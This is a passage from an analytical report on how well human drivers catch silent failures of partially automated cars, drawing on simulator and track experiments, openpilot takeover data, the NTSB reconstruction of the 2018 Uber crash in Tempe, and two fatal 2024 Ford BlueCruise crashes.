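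Pipkorn and colleagues' timings fit this reading. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same point, roughly 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the median low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. Drivers also showed surprise two seconds earlier when the obstacle was a car than when it was a bag, yet they did not steer significantly earlier, and they crashed about equally often (8 of 30 and 13 of 46).

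Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows in the driver's eye, slowly at first and then very fast. People who are driving themselves brake when the image grows faster than they expect. People who believe the automation is about to brake tolerate more growth before they conclude that something is wrong.

The trust figures call for caution because the drivers gave their ratings after the event, and those who had just hit a garbage bag may have reported trusting the car to explain the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a proven cause. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but that result is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11%.

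Gaze also mattered. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Just before the obstacle came into view, about 70% of the eventual crashers were looking ahead on average, compared with 86% of the others. "Expectation rather than gaze" is thus a fair description of only the last few seconds of the drive. Expectation and gaze are probably linked, because a person who expects the car to cope has less reason to watch the road.

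The experiment has no comparison group of people driving the car themselves. Some of them might have hit the obstacle too, and a few might have driven over a garbage bag on purpose, though they would be unlikely to do that with what looked like a car. An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues discuss, comes closer to the right comparison. Some of its drivers used adaptive cruise control, which failed without warning when the car in front braked. Others used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never responds to the car in front. Drivers with the more capable system took longer to brake. Koopman predicted the same pattern for traffic lights, where people act promptly if they know that the car never will.

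### Instructions and hands on the wheel

In Victor and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). Drivers whose hands were already on the wheel did not steer any earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the result might differ for another kind of error, since a driver holding the wheel can resist a sudden wrong swerve almost by reflex. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. More drivers then caught the car drifting out of its lane without warning.

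Thorough instruction did not prevent the crashes. Every driver in three of the four experimental groups had classroom training, and 12 of these 45 drivers crashed (27%). In the fourth group, where about half had only read written instructions, 9 of 31 crashed (29%). The groups differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence on whether classroom training works better than written instructions. It is stronger evidence that people can hear about a limitation and still not believe in it when they see it on the road later that day. Bainbridge's doubts about training concerned faults that nobody had foreseen, but here the researchers had foreseen the fault and described it to the drivers.

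### Takeovers after a request

Most research on takeovers covers the easier case where the car asks the driver to take control. The results apply mainly to Level 3 cars, but people often cite them as if they applied to any car that hands over control.

The time drivers need to take back control varies widely. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues estimated how it depends on urgency, how many seconds the car allows, the form of the request, and what else the driver is doing, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured non-emergency takeovers, which took drivers between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They argued that researchers should report the whole distribution instead of an average, since a few people take much longer than the rest. At 70 miles an hour, the fastest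 driver in their study would have travelled 59 metres before taking control, and the slowest about 800 metres. A carmaker that designed its takeover request around the average driver would give slower drivers too little time, although some of them would presumably hurry if the request sounded urgent.

These times usually run from the request to the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals. That movement is practised and quick, but deciding how to steer or brake takes longer, because the driver has to find the surrounding vehicles, watch them long enough to judge their speeds, and work out what prompted the request. Bainbridge's operators came in early because they also needed time to see what was happening before taking over. A driver who takes the wheel quickly may still swerve into an occupied lane. Wang and Zhou report that later research found takeover time alone a poor guide to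 safety, because the quality of a takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

Figures from experiments with takeover requests do not transfer directly to silent failures. A driver who hears a request knows at once that he must act. After a silent failure he must first realise this himself, and the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg track went wrong at this step. But a Level 3 driver may have been reading when the request came, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already. The first difference makes the figures too favourable for silent failures and the second makes them too unfavourable, so only experiments without a request can show the net effect.

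Earlier experiments of that sort suggest that distraction explains much of why drivers respond poorly to the car's mistakes. Louw and colleagues made lane-keeping systems fail without warning and found that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

### Showing the driver what the car perceives

Norman blamed accidents with automation on missing feedback. If he was right, drivers should find it easier to catch failures the car doesn't warn them about when it continuously shows what it perceives and plans to do. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that moves like a car.

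A head-up display projected graphics onto the drivers' view of the road. For one group, it drew coloured boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the car had detected. Another group saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, together with its stopping distance. A third group saw both, and a fourth had no display. Each group had twelve drivers, half of whom drove by day and half by night.

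Every driver faced six silent failures on a loop through a virtual town. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first and the driver had to infer it from a clue, such as an advertising board beside a bend that hid a pedestrian until he stepped out. The hazard or the clue was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. During a failure, the display showed the car's mistake by leaving out the box around the pedestrian or drawing the green line straight through him, so an alert driver could have seen the error before the car's movement revealed it.

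Wang and colleagues counted 218 events out of a possible 288. The drivers took over in 186 of them and failed to do so in 32, or 15%. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for a hazard in plain view than for a hidden one. The type of display had no statistically significant effect on takeovers once Wang and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

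They did find an indirect effect through drivers' awareness of the situation. They asked drivers after each event how aware they had been, then separately estimated how much each display raised awareness and how much greater awareness raised the chance of a takeover. The indirect effect is the product of these two estimates. For the boxes, it was 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. In standardised units, the effects were modest but all statistically significant: 0.18 for the boxes, 0.14 for the planned path, and 0.10 for both together.

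The displays helped through awareness but made no significant difference overall, perhaps partly because the experiment was small. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 48 drivers they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so their result is weak evidence that it has no effect. The indirect effect is also uncertain, because the drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. Drivers who had just hit a virtual pedestrian were unlikely to say they had been fully aware of him. Some of the link between awareness and takeovers may therefore come from the outcomes influencing the ratings.

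The displays also affected trust, but not in proportion to their effect on awareness. Direct comparisons with the drivers who had no display found significant differences. Across the experiment, awareness averaged 5.2 points and trust averaged 46.

| Display | Awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 16 points higher |
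| Both | No significant difference | 21 points higher |

In the path analysis, which measures awareness somewhat differently, the other two displays also improved drivers' awareness, but by less than the boxes did. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path were less aware than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view became crowded.

The trust column is a little worrying because all the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment had high trust in the car. A smooth green line on the road ahead may reassure people more than it informs them, and a maker that judged its display by customer satisfaction would probably choose that line. The boxes seem better, although the driver must notice when one is missing, which is harder than noticing one that is there. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve responses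 to silent failures. Displays of this kind probably help somewhat, but how much is uncertain.

### Steering together with the car

Another remedy is shared steering, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, and each can sense what the other is doing. This resembles the collaboration that Norman recommended in place of supervision. The alternative is traded steering, in which the car has full control until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel to take over completely.

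George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two in a virtual-reality simulator at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants travelled along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no pedals to operate, and overtook slower vehicles while others came towards them. Each participant did one trial without automation and eight with it, four for each kind of steering. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it, and the participant had to intervene to prevent a collision. The instructions had warned participants that the system might make detection errors that could lead to collisions, and told them, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely."

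The results favoured shared steering. George and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results normally vary.

| Measure | Traded steering compared with shared steering |
|---|---|
| Reaction time after the car began to steer towards the motorcycle | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
| Greatest force that the driver applied to the wheel | 0.57 higher |
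| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 shorter |
| Number of interventions per trial | 1.37 lower |

The reaction times for shared and traded steering are not quite comparable. George and colleagues counted a reaction as starting when the driver's force began to oppose the car's with shared steering, but when the driver had pushed hard enough to take control with traded steering. They also counted interventions differently. The shortest time to collision does not depend on these definitions and is closer to what matters for safety. Shared steering still did better by that measure, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.03).

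Shared steering also has drawbacks. Some participants complained that the car pushed against their intentions, and others that they had to stay constantly vigilant, though that vigilance may help them catch errors. Participants who reacted later to the failure tended to report a stronger feeling of control, which is a reason to doubt that drivers can judge their own readiness. George and colleagues expected the opposite, and suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, small one. They call their results preliminary because they had few participants, all aged 23 to 36 and mostly from one university. They also kept both steering systems deliberately simple, so better versions might perform differently.

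### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings of ordinary driving avoid many of the artificial features of an experiment. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models with Level 2 systems. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that either drove the car or recorded what the carmaker's own system did. They excluded takeovers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed 6,206 that happened during lane keeping or car following.

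In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, and found that in 78.5% of these cases it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, by which time a car going 70 miles an hour would have travelled 37 metres.

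This does not mean that most drivers reacted badly, because even adequate braking can let the time to collision fall at first. For a gap *s* and a closing speed *c*, a driver who brakes steadily avoids a collision by slowing, relative to the car ahead, at more than *c*²/2*s*. The time to collision rises at once only if the car slows at more than twice that rate, *c*²/*s*. If the gap is 40 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared comfortably prevents a crash, but the time to collision still falls at first. The finding does show that when a takeover is counted at the moment of disengagement, the driver still has the hard part left to do.

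Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver typically would. This is encouraging because it means at least some of them were watching closely enough to notice. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 97 of them, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late, or did not match it. Some of these may have been silent failures that a driver caught, but the recordings cannot show whether the car's own system had made the error.

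The recordings contain only takeovers that happened, so they cannot be used to calculate how often drivers miss the car's errors. If a driver missed an error and it caused no harm, there was no takeover to record. The drivers who contributed recordings had also chosen to install special software in their cars, and may understand driver assistance better than most owners do.

### Which way the results probably err

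The experiments differ from ordinary driving in ways that bias the measured miss rates in opposite directions. Warning the participants almost certainly makes the rates too low. In every experiment, they knew that the car could make mistakes and that researchers were observing them, whereas owners read a manual once, if at all, and drive with no researcher in the car.

Repeated failures have the same effect, only more strongly. George and colleagues' participants had eight failures in roughly 14 minutes of driving. Wang and colleagues gave their drivers a practice failure, then six more about five minutes apart. After the second or third failure, drivers expect trouble, and the experiment no longer measures how people behave when trouble is rare. Victor and colleagues avoided this by giving each driver only one failure. Their miss rate was 28%, compared with 15% in the simulator with displays.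 One would expect this difference if rarity matters, but the hazards and the cars were so different that the comparison proves little.

Wang and colleagues' scoring also makes their 15% look too good. They counted a takeover as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, then skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the crash. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 30 miles an hour, an emergency stop takes about 13 metres, which the car covers in roughly one second, so many of the drivers counted as successful might still have hit the pedestrian.

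Other features of the experiments probably make the measured miss rates too high. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and drivers on the test track might have assumed that the researchers in the back would prevent serious harm. Drivers wait longer to intervene when they feel safe. The researchers also chose difficult hazards, because they would have learned nothing from a failure that every driver caught, so the miss rate for an obstacle that appears three seconds ahead does not apply to a car that hesitates at an empty junction.

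The effect of short sessions is less clear. The car drove for only half an hour without a mistake, and a year of commuting may make drivers far more complacent than that. But the drivers had no chance to learn where their car was weak, as Koopman thinks owners do, and half an hour on an empty track behind a single car may be duller than most real journeys. Long-term users could be better than these participants at catching familiar errors and worse at catching unfamiliar ones.

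The simulator figures are probably too low for the hazards they cover. Some biases in the Volvo figure raise it and others lower it, so 28% is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate for drivers in general. But the experiment shows that the miss rate can be large even among people who have had instructions and reminders and are looking straight at the obstacle, so a driver can't be assumed to be a reliable backup just because their eyes are open.

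These three experiments do not establish step 5 of the argument, that better software can make a supervised car more dangerous. None of them varied how often the car failed, so they don't show how the miss rate changes as errors become rarer. Testing this with realistic intervals between failures would be very expensive. Each driver provides only one unbiased observation, because the first failure alerts the driver to the possibility of another. To tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence, a maker would need about 2,300 drivers in each group, all of whom had used the car long enough to relax. The result would apply to only one kind of error and one version of the software.

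## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driverless system that Uber was developing, not a privately owned Level 2 car. Uber meant the system to reach Level 4 on routes mapped in advance, and it paid a safety operator to sit at the wheel and correct the software's mistakes.

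The supervising driver in the Tempe crash worked under close to the most favourable conditions for the role. Rafaela Vasquez was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and the software. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, and had to pass written and driving tests at the end of the second week. They then worked with a mentor, who either approved them or decided they needed more training. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Their only other duty was to note unusual events on a tablet, which took one or two taps.

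The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk.

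| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar, which measures distance by laser, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | New classification, so no earlier positions to go on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Classification holds long enough to predict movement |
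| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Each change discards her earlier positions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Earlier positions lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Classification holds |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Positions lost; software plans to steer around her |
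| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No room left to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0 | – | – | Impact at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a likely goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the likely goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the earlier positions, so it did not use several seconds of Herzberg's movement across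 the road as evidence that she was crossing.

### Why Uber built the software this way

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In ISO 21448's terms, the car had functional insufficiencies, and its errors occurred in the recognition and prediction stages described earlier.

The NTSB does not explain why the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. One plausible reason is that a change of classification may mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions could produce a false path. The rules about goals are easier to explain, because most vehicles follow lanes and many pedestrians use crosswalks. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, though it could project the person's path from their speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It had no basis for guessing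 where an unknown object was heading, so it assigned the object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

Uber had not included jaywalking among the possible goals its software considered for pedestrians, though it could have foreseen the need. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this hazard.

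Uber introduced the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, to keep the car from making extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist. Software under development sometimes detects such hazards. Braking suddenly for them can lead to a rear-end collision. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the previous 18 months, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not say that sudden braking was the cause. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over, but no sound or light signalled that the delay had begun.

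When the delay ended, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up slowly, so the car took about 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Removing the delay would therefore have helped only somewhat. By rough calculation, braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35.

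The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched these off whenever its software was driving because, according to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly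 before hitting it.

The operator could not see any of these choices from the driver's seat. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not how the software had classified the objects around it. Disabled emergency braking also feels the same as working emergency braking until the car needs it. Operators learned about the system's limitations in training, but the car did not alert them when one became dangerous.

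### What the operator was doing

The NTSB found that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone. In the three minutes before the crash she looked there 23 times. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

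Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while the show played, according to Fox News. If so, she was paying attention to work rather than the road.

Familiarity seems to explain Vasquez's inattention better than the length of her shift does. She had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She had started her shift at 7:30 p.m. and had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened at 9:58. She had slept or had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. In Bainbridge's account, visual attention fails after half an hour,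 but the software had been driving without interruption for only 19 minutes.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the supervising driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the impact gave her only 0.2 seconds, in which the car travelled about 12 feet.

When Vasquez began her training, each test car had two operators, one watching the road from the driver's seat and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber combined the jobs in September and October 2017, after the tablet had made recording simpler, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard. A second person would also have reminded the operator of her duties, and would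 presumably have objected to her watching a television show.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

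### When an attentive operator could have known

An operator watching the road would have had to notice both that Herzberg was crossing and that the car was not going to brake for her. Her crossing was probably clear about 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car had just come out of a curve and she was 243 feet away, entering the lane next to the car's. The NTSB found that the street lights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her.

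There was no single moment when it became clear that something was wrong. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would have needed to start about 3.5 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. From then on, the lack of braking was evidence of a problem, but weak evidence at first, because the car might have been about to brake harder. The car also slowed by about 1 mph between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. An operator could have mistaken this for the start of a response to Herzberg.

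The last chance to stop came about 1.1 seconds before impact. Police found in tests that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 67 feet, about the distance it had left at that point. (The NTSB put the deadline earlier, 1.9 seconds after the car left the curve, but it seems to have subtracted the time needed to stop without allowing for the shorter distance a car covers while braking.) An operator who waited to see whether the car would brake therefore had a little over two seconds to become suspicious, decide and reach full braking. The software identified an emergency only near the end of that period, and it sounded its alert 0.9 seconds too late.

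Uber more or less wanted its operators to wait in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that the company expected them to intervene if a collision was imminent, but not if the software had merely made an error of judgement. An operator could not easily tell these cases apart in time. The safest response was to brake as soon as Herzberg was in the road, without trying to predict what the software would do, but an operator who braked this way for every pedestrian would have spoiled much of the test.

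The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Marc Green disagrees in *Death By Uber 3*, arguing that many people driving an ordinary car would have hit Herzberg in the poor light, and that someone supervising a reliable car would have done worse. He cites a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009), in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before entering the lane. People driving for themselves responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

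If those response times applied in Tempe, the result would depend on what prompted the operator to act. An operator who began reacting to Herzberg herself 3.9 seconds before impact would have braked in time, even with a response time of 2.4 seconds. One who reacted only to the car's failure to brake gently would have reached the brake 1.1 seconds before impact, with no margin. If that operator had braked half a second later, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph, unless its slowing had given her time to get clear. Green is therefore probably too pessimistic about an operator who was really watching the road, but he has a good case about one who was watching it and trusting the car, as the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg track were.

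The visibility evidence does not settle the dispute. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards another officer with a bicycle and saw her from 637 feet, but he was driving at 5 mph in a test of pedestrian visibility. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

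Green also describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2020) that bears on whether better software makes supervisors less alert. At first, the simulated car sometimes failed to brake for pedestrians crossing in front of it, and its supervisors stayed vigilant and avoided collisions. In later trials, the car braked correctly for every pedestrian until a final failure, when most of the supervised cars hit the pedestrian. Unlike the experiments discussed earlier, this one varied how reliable the car was. Because the reliable trials came second, boredom may explain part of the difference. Failures in both conditions were also far more common than on a real road.

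### The dispute over responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

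The criminal case concerned only the operator. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the matter to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she did not explain why. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable". Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Meyer (2019).

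Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, and questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation.

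The argument that Uber's safety culture was the main cause rests on how much the company could have done. Its test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but it had removed her colleague, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and seldom checked whether she was watching. According to Streetsblog, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was. Green considers human nature the hardest part of such a system to change and would have changed the circumstances instead. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, suggested in a separate statement that management had also become complacent, since it withdrew the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

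Uber's later changes support this view. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators back in each car, limited each operator to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalking, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

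Vasquez bears some blame for her distraction, because she had put her phone in the console before the drive began and knew that Uber prohibited using it. The NTSB nevertheless called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both explanations can be true, since a person is more likely to watch a show at the wheel after 73 uneventful laps than on the first. How deliberate her conduct was matters a great deal for assigning blame, but less for preventing crashes. Although it is easier to see which remedies matter after a crash than before it, Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught others using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that somebody would not be watching when the software failed.

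In 2019, states differed in how much they relied on a safety operator. California required operators to have special training and to monitor the car actively. Pennsylvania's voluntary guidance, which the Tempe crash had influenced, called for a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. For cars with nobody inside, Arizona required the developer to state in writing that the car could bring itself to a safe stop. The developer did not have to submit anything if an operator was aboard, and the NTSB noted that other companies could still test there as Uber had.

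## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free system

Ford sells a Level 2 system called BlueCruise to the public. Unlike Uber's system in Tempe, it automatically checks the driver's eyes and sounds an alert when the driver looks away from the road for too long. It allows hands-free driving only on certain motorways with detailed maps, at up to 80 mph. Within eight days in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

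### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped in the lane. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man returning to Houston, knew his car well. He had bought it new, and it had covered almost 12,000 miles. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. The road was dry, straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, although he did not remember seeing any.

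He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. Its record of where he was looking covers the last five seconds. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Approximate distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 550 to 390 feet |
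| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 390 to 350 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 350 to 180 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 180 to 130 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 130 to 20 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 20 feet to impact |

He looked at the road for one second out of the five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage in the NTSB's report gives a total of at most 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to one second.)

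Only the driver's first glance came early enough for him to stop before hitting the Honda. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 260 feet to stop from 75 mph, so he had to start braking at least 2.4 seconds before impact, and at that point he was looking at the screen. By rough calculation, the Honda appeared slightly less than one degree wide at the first glance, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, and its image grew by an eighth in the 0.4 seconds he looked. That growth was the main sign that the Honda was stationary rather than moving ahead of him.

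People can recognise a hazard that quickly if they expect one. The NTSB cites an experiment with short video clips, half of which contained a hazard, in which viewers needed between a quarter and half a second to reach 80% accuracy. In another experiment, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. Neither experiment involved automation, so rarity alone seems to raise the miss rate, even among people who are looking. Someone driving an ordinary car on an empty motorway doesn't expect a stopped vehicle either, but they have to look at the road to stay in the lane.

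About two weeks after the crash, the driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", according to Ford's notes. He may have believed it; several participants in the Delft steering experiment also felt in control even though they had reacted late.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars then struck a Toyota Corolla that was passing in the next lane. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

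The stopped cars were in a work zone with narrowed lanes, a temporary speed limit of 45 mph and little direct lighting. The Corolla's driver had seen hazard lights flashing on a stopped car. The Elantra's rear lights appear lit in the Ford's camera images, though these could be reflections.

The Ford's 23-year-old driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test found cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car warned her to look at the road. It recorded her eyes as pointing forward throughout the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding an object that resembles a phone.

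At her speed, an alert driver would have had much less time to respond. The road curved over a slight crest, but a driver with an unobstructed view could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. The table starts from that distance, and its last two rows again assume braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| | At 72 mph | At the 45 mph limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 524 feet | 5 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
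| Distance needed to stop | 240 feet | 95 feet |
| Time to react and still stop short | 2.7 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

Another car may have blocked the driver's view of the Elantra until shortly before the crash. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved out of the left lane to avoid the Elantra, but the NTSB could not establish when. Two seconds before impact, when the Elantra was 209 feet away, the Ford's sensors detected a car in the next lane that was probably the Genesis. If the Elantra became visible only then, no driver could have stopped in time from 72 mph at this braking rate. A driver going 45 mph could have taken up to 1.7 seconds to react and still stopped in time.

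### The drivers who steered clear

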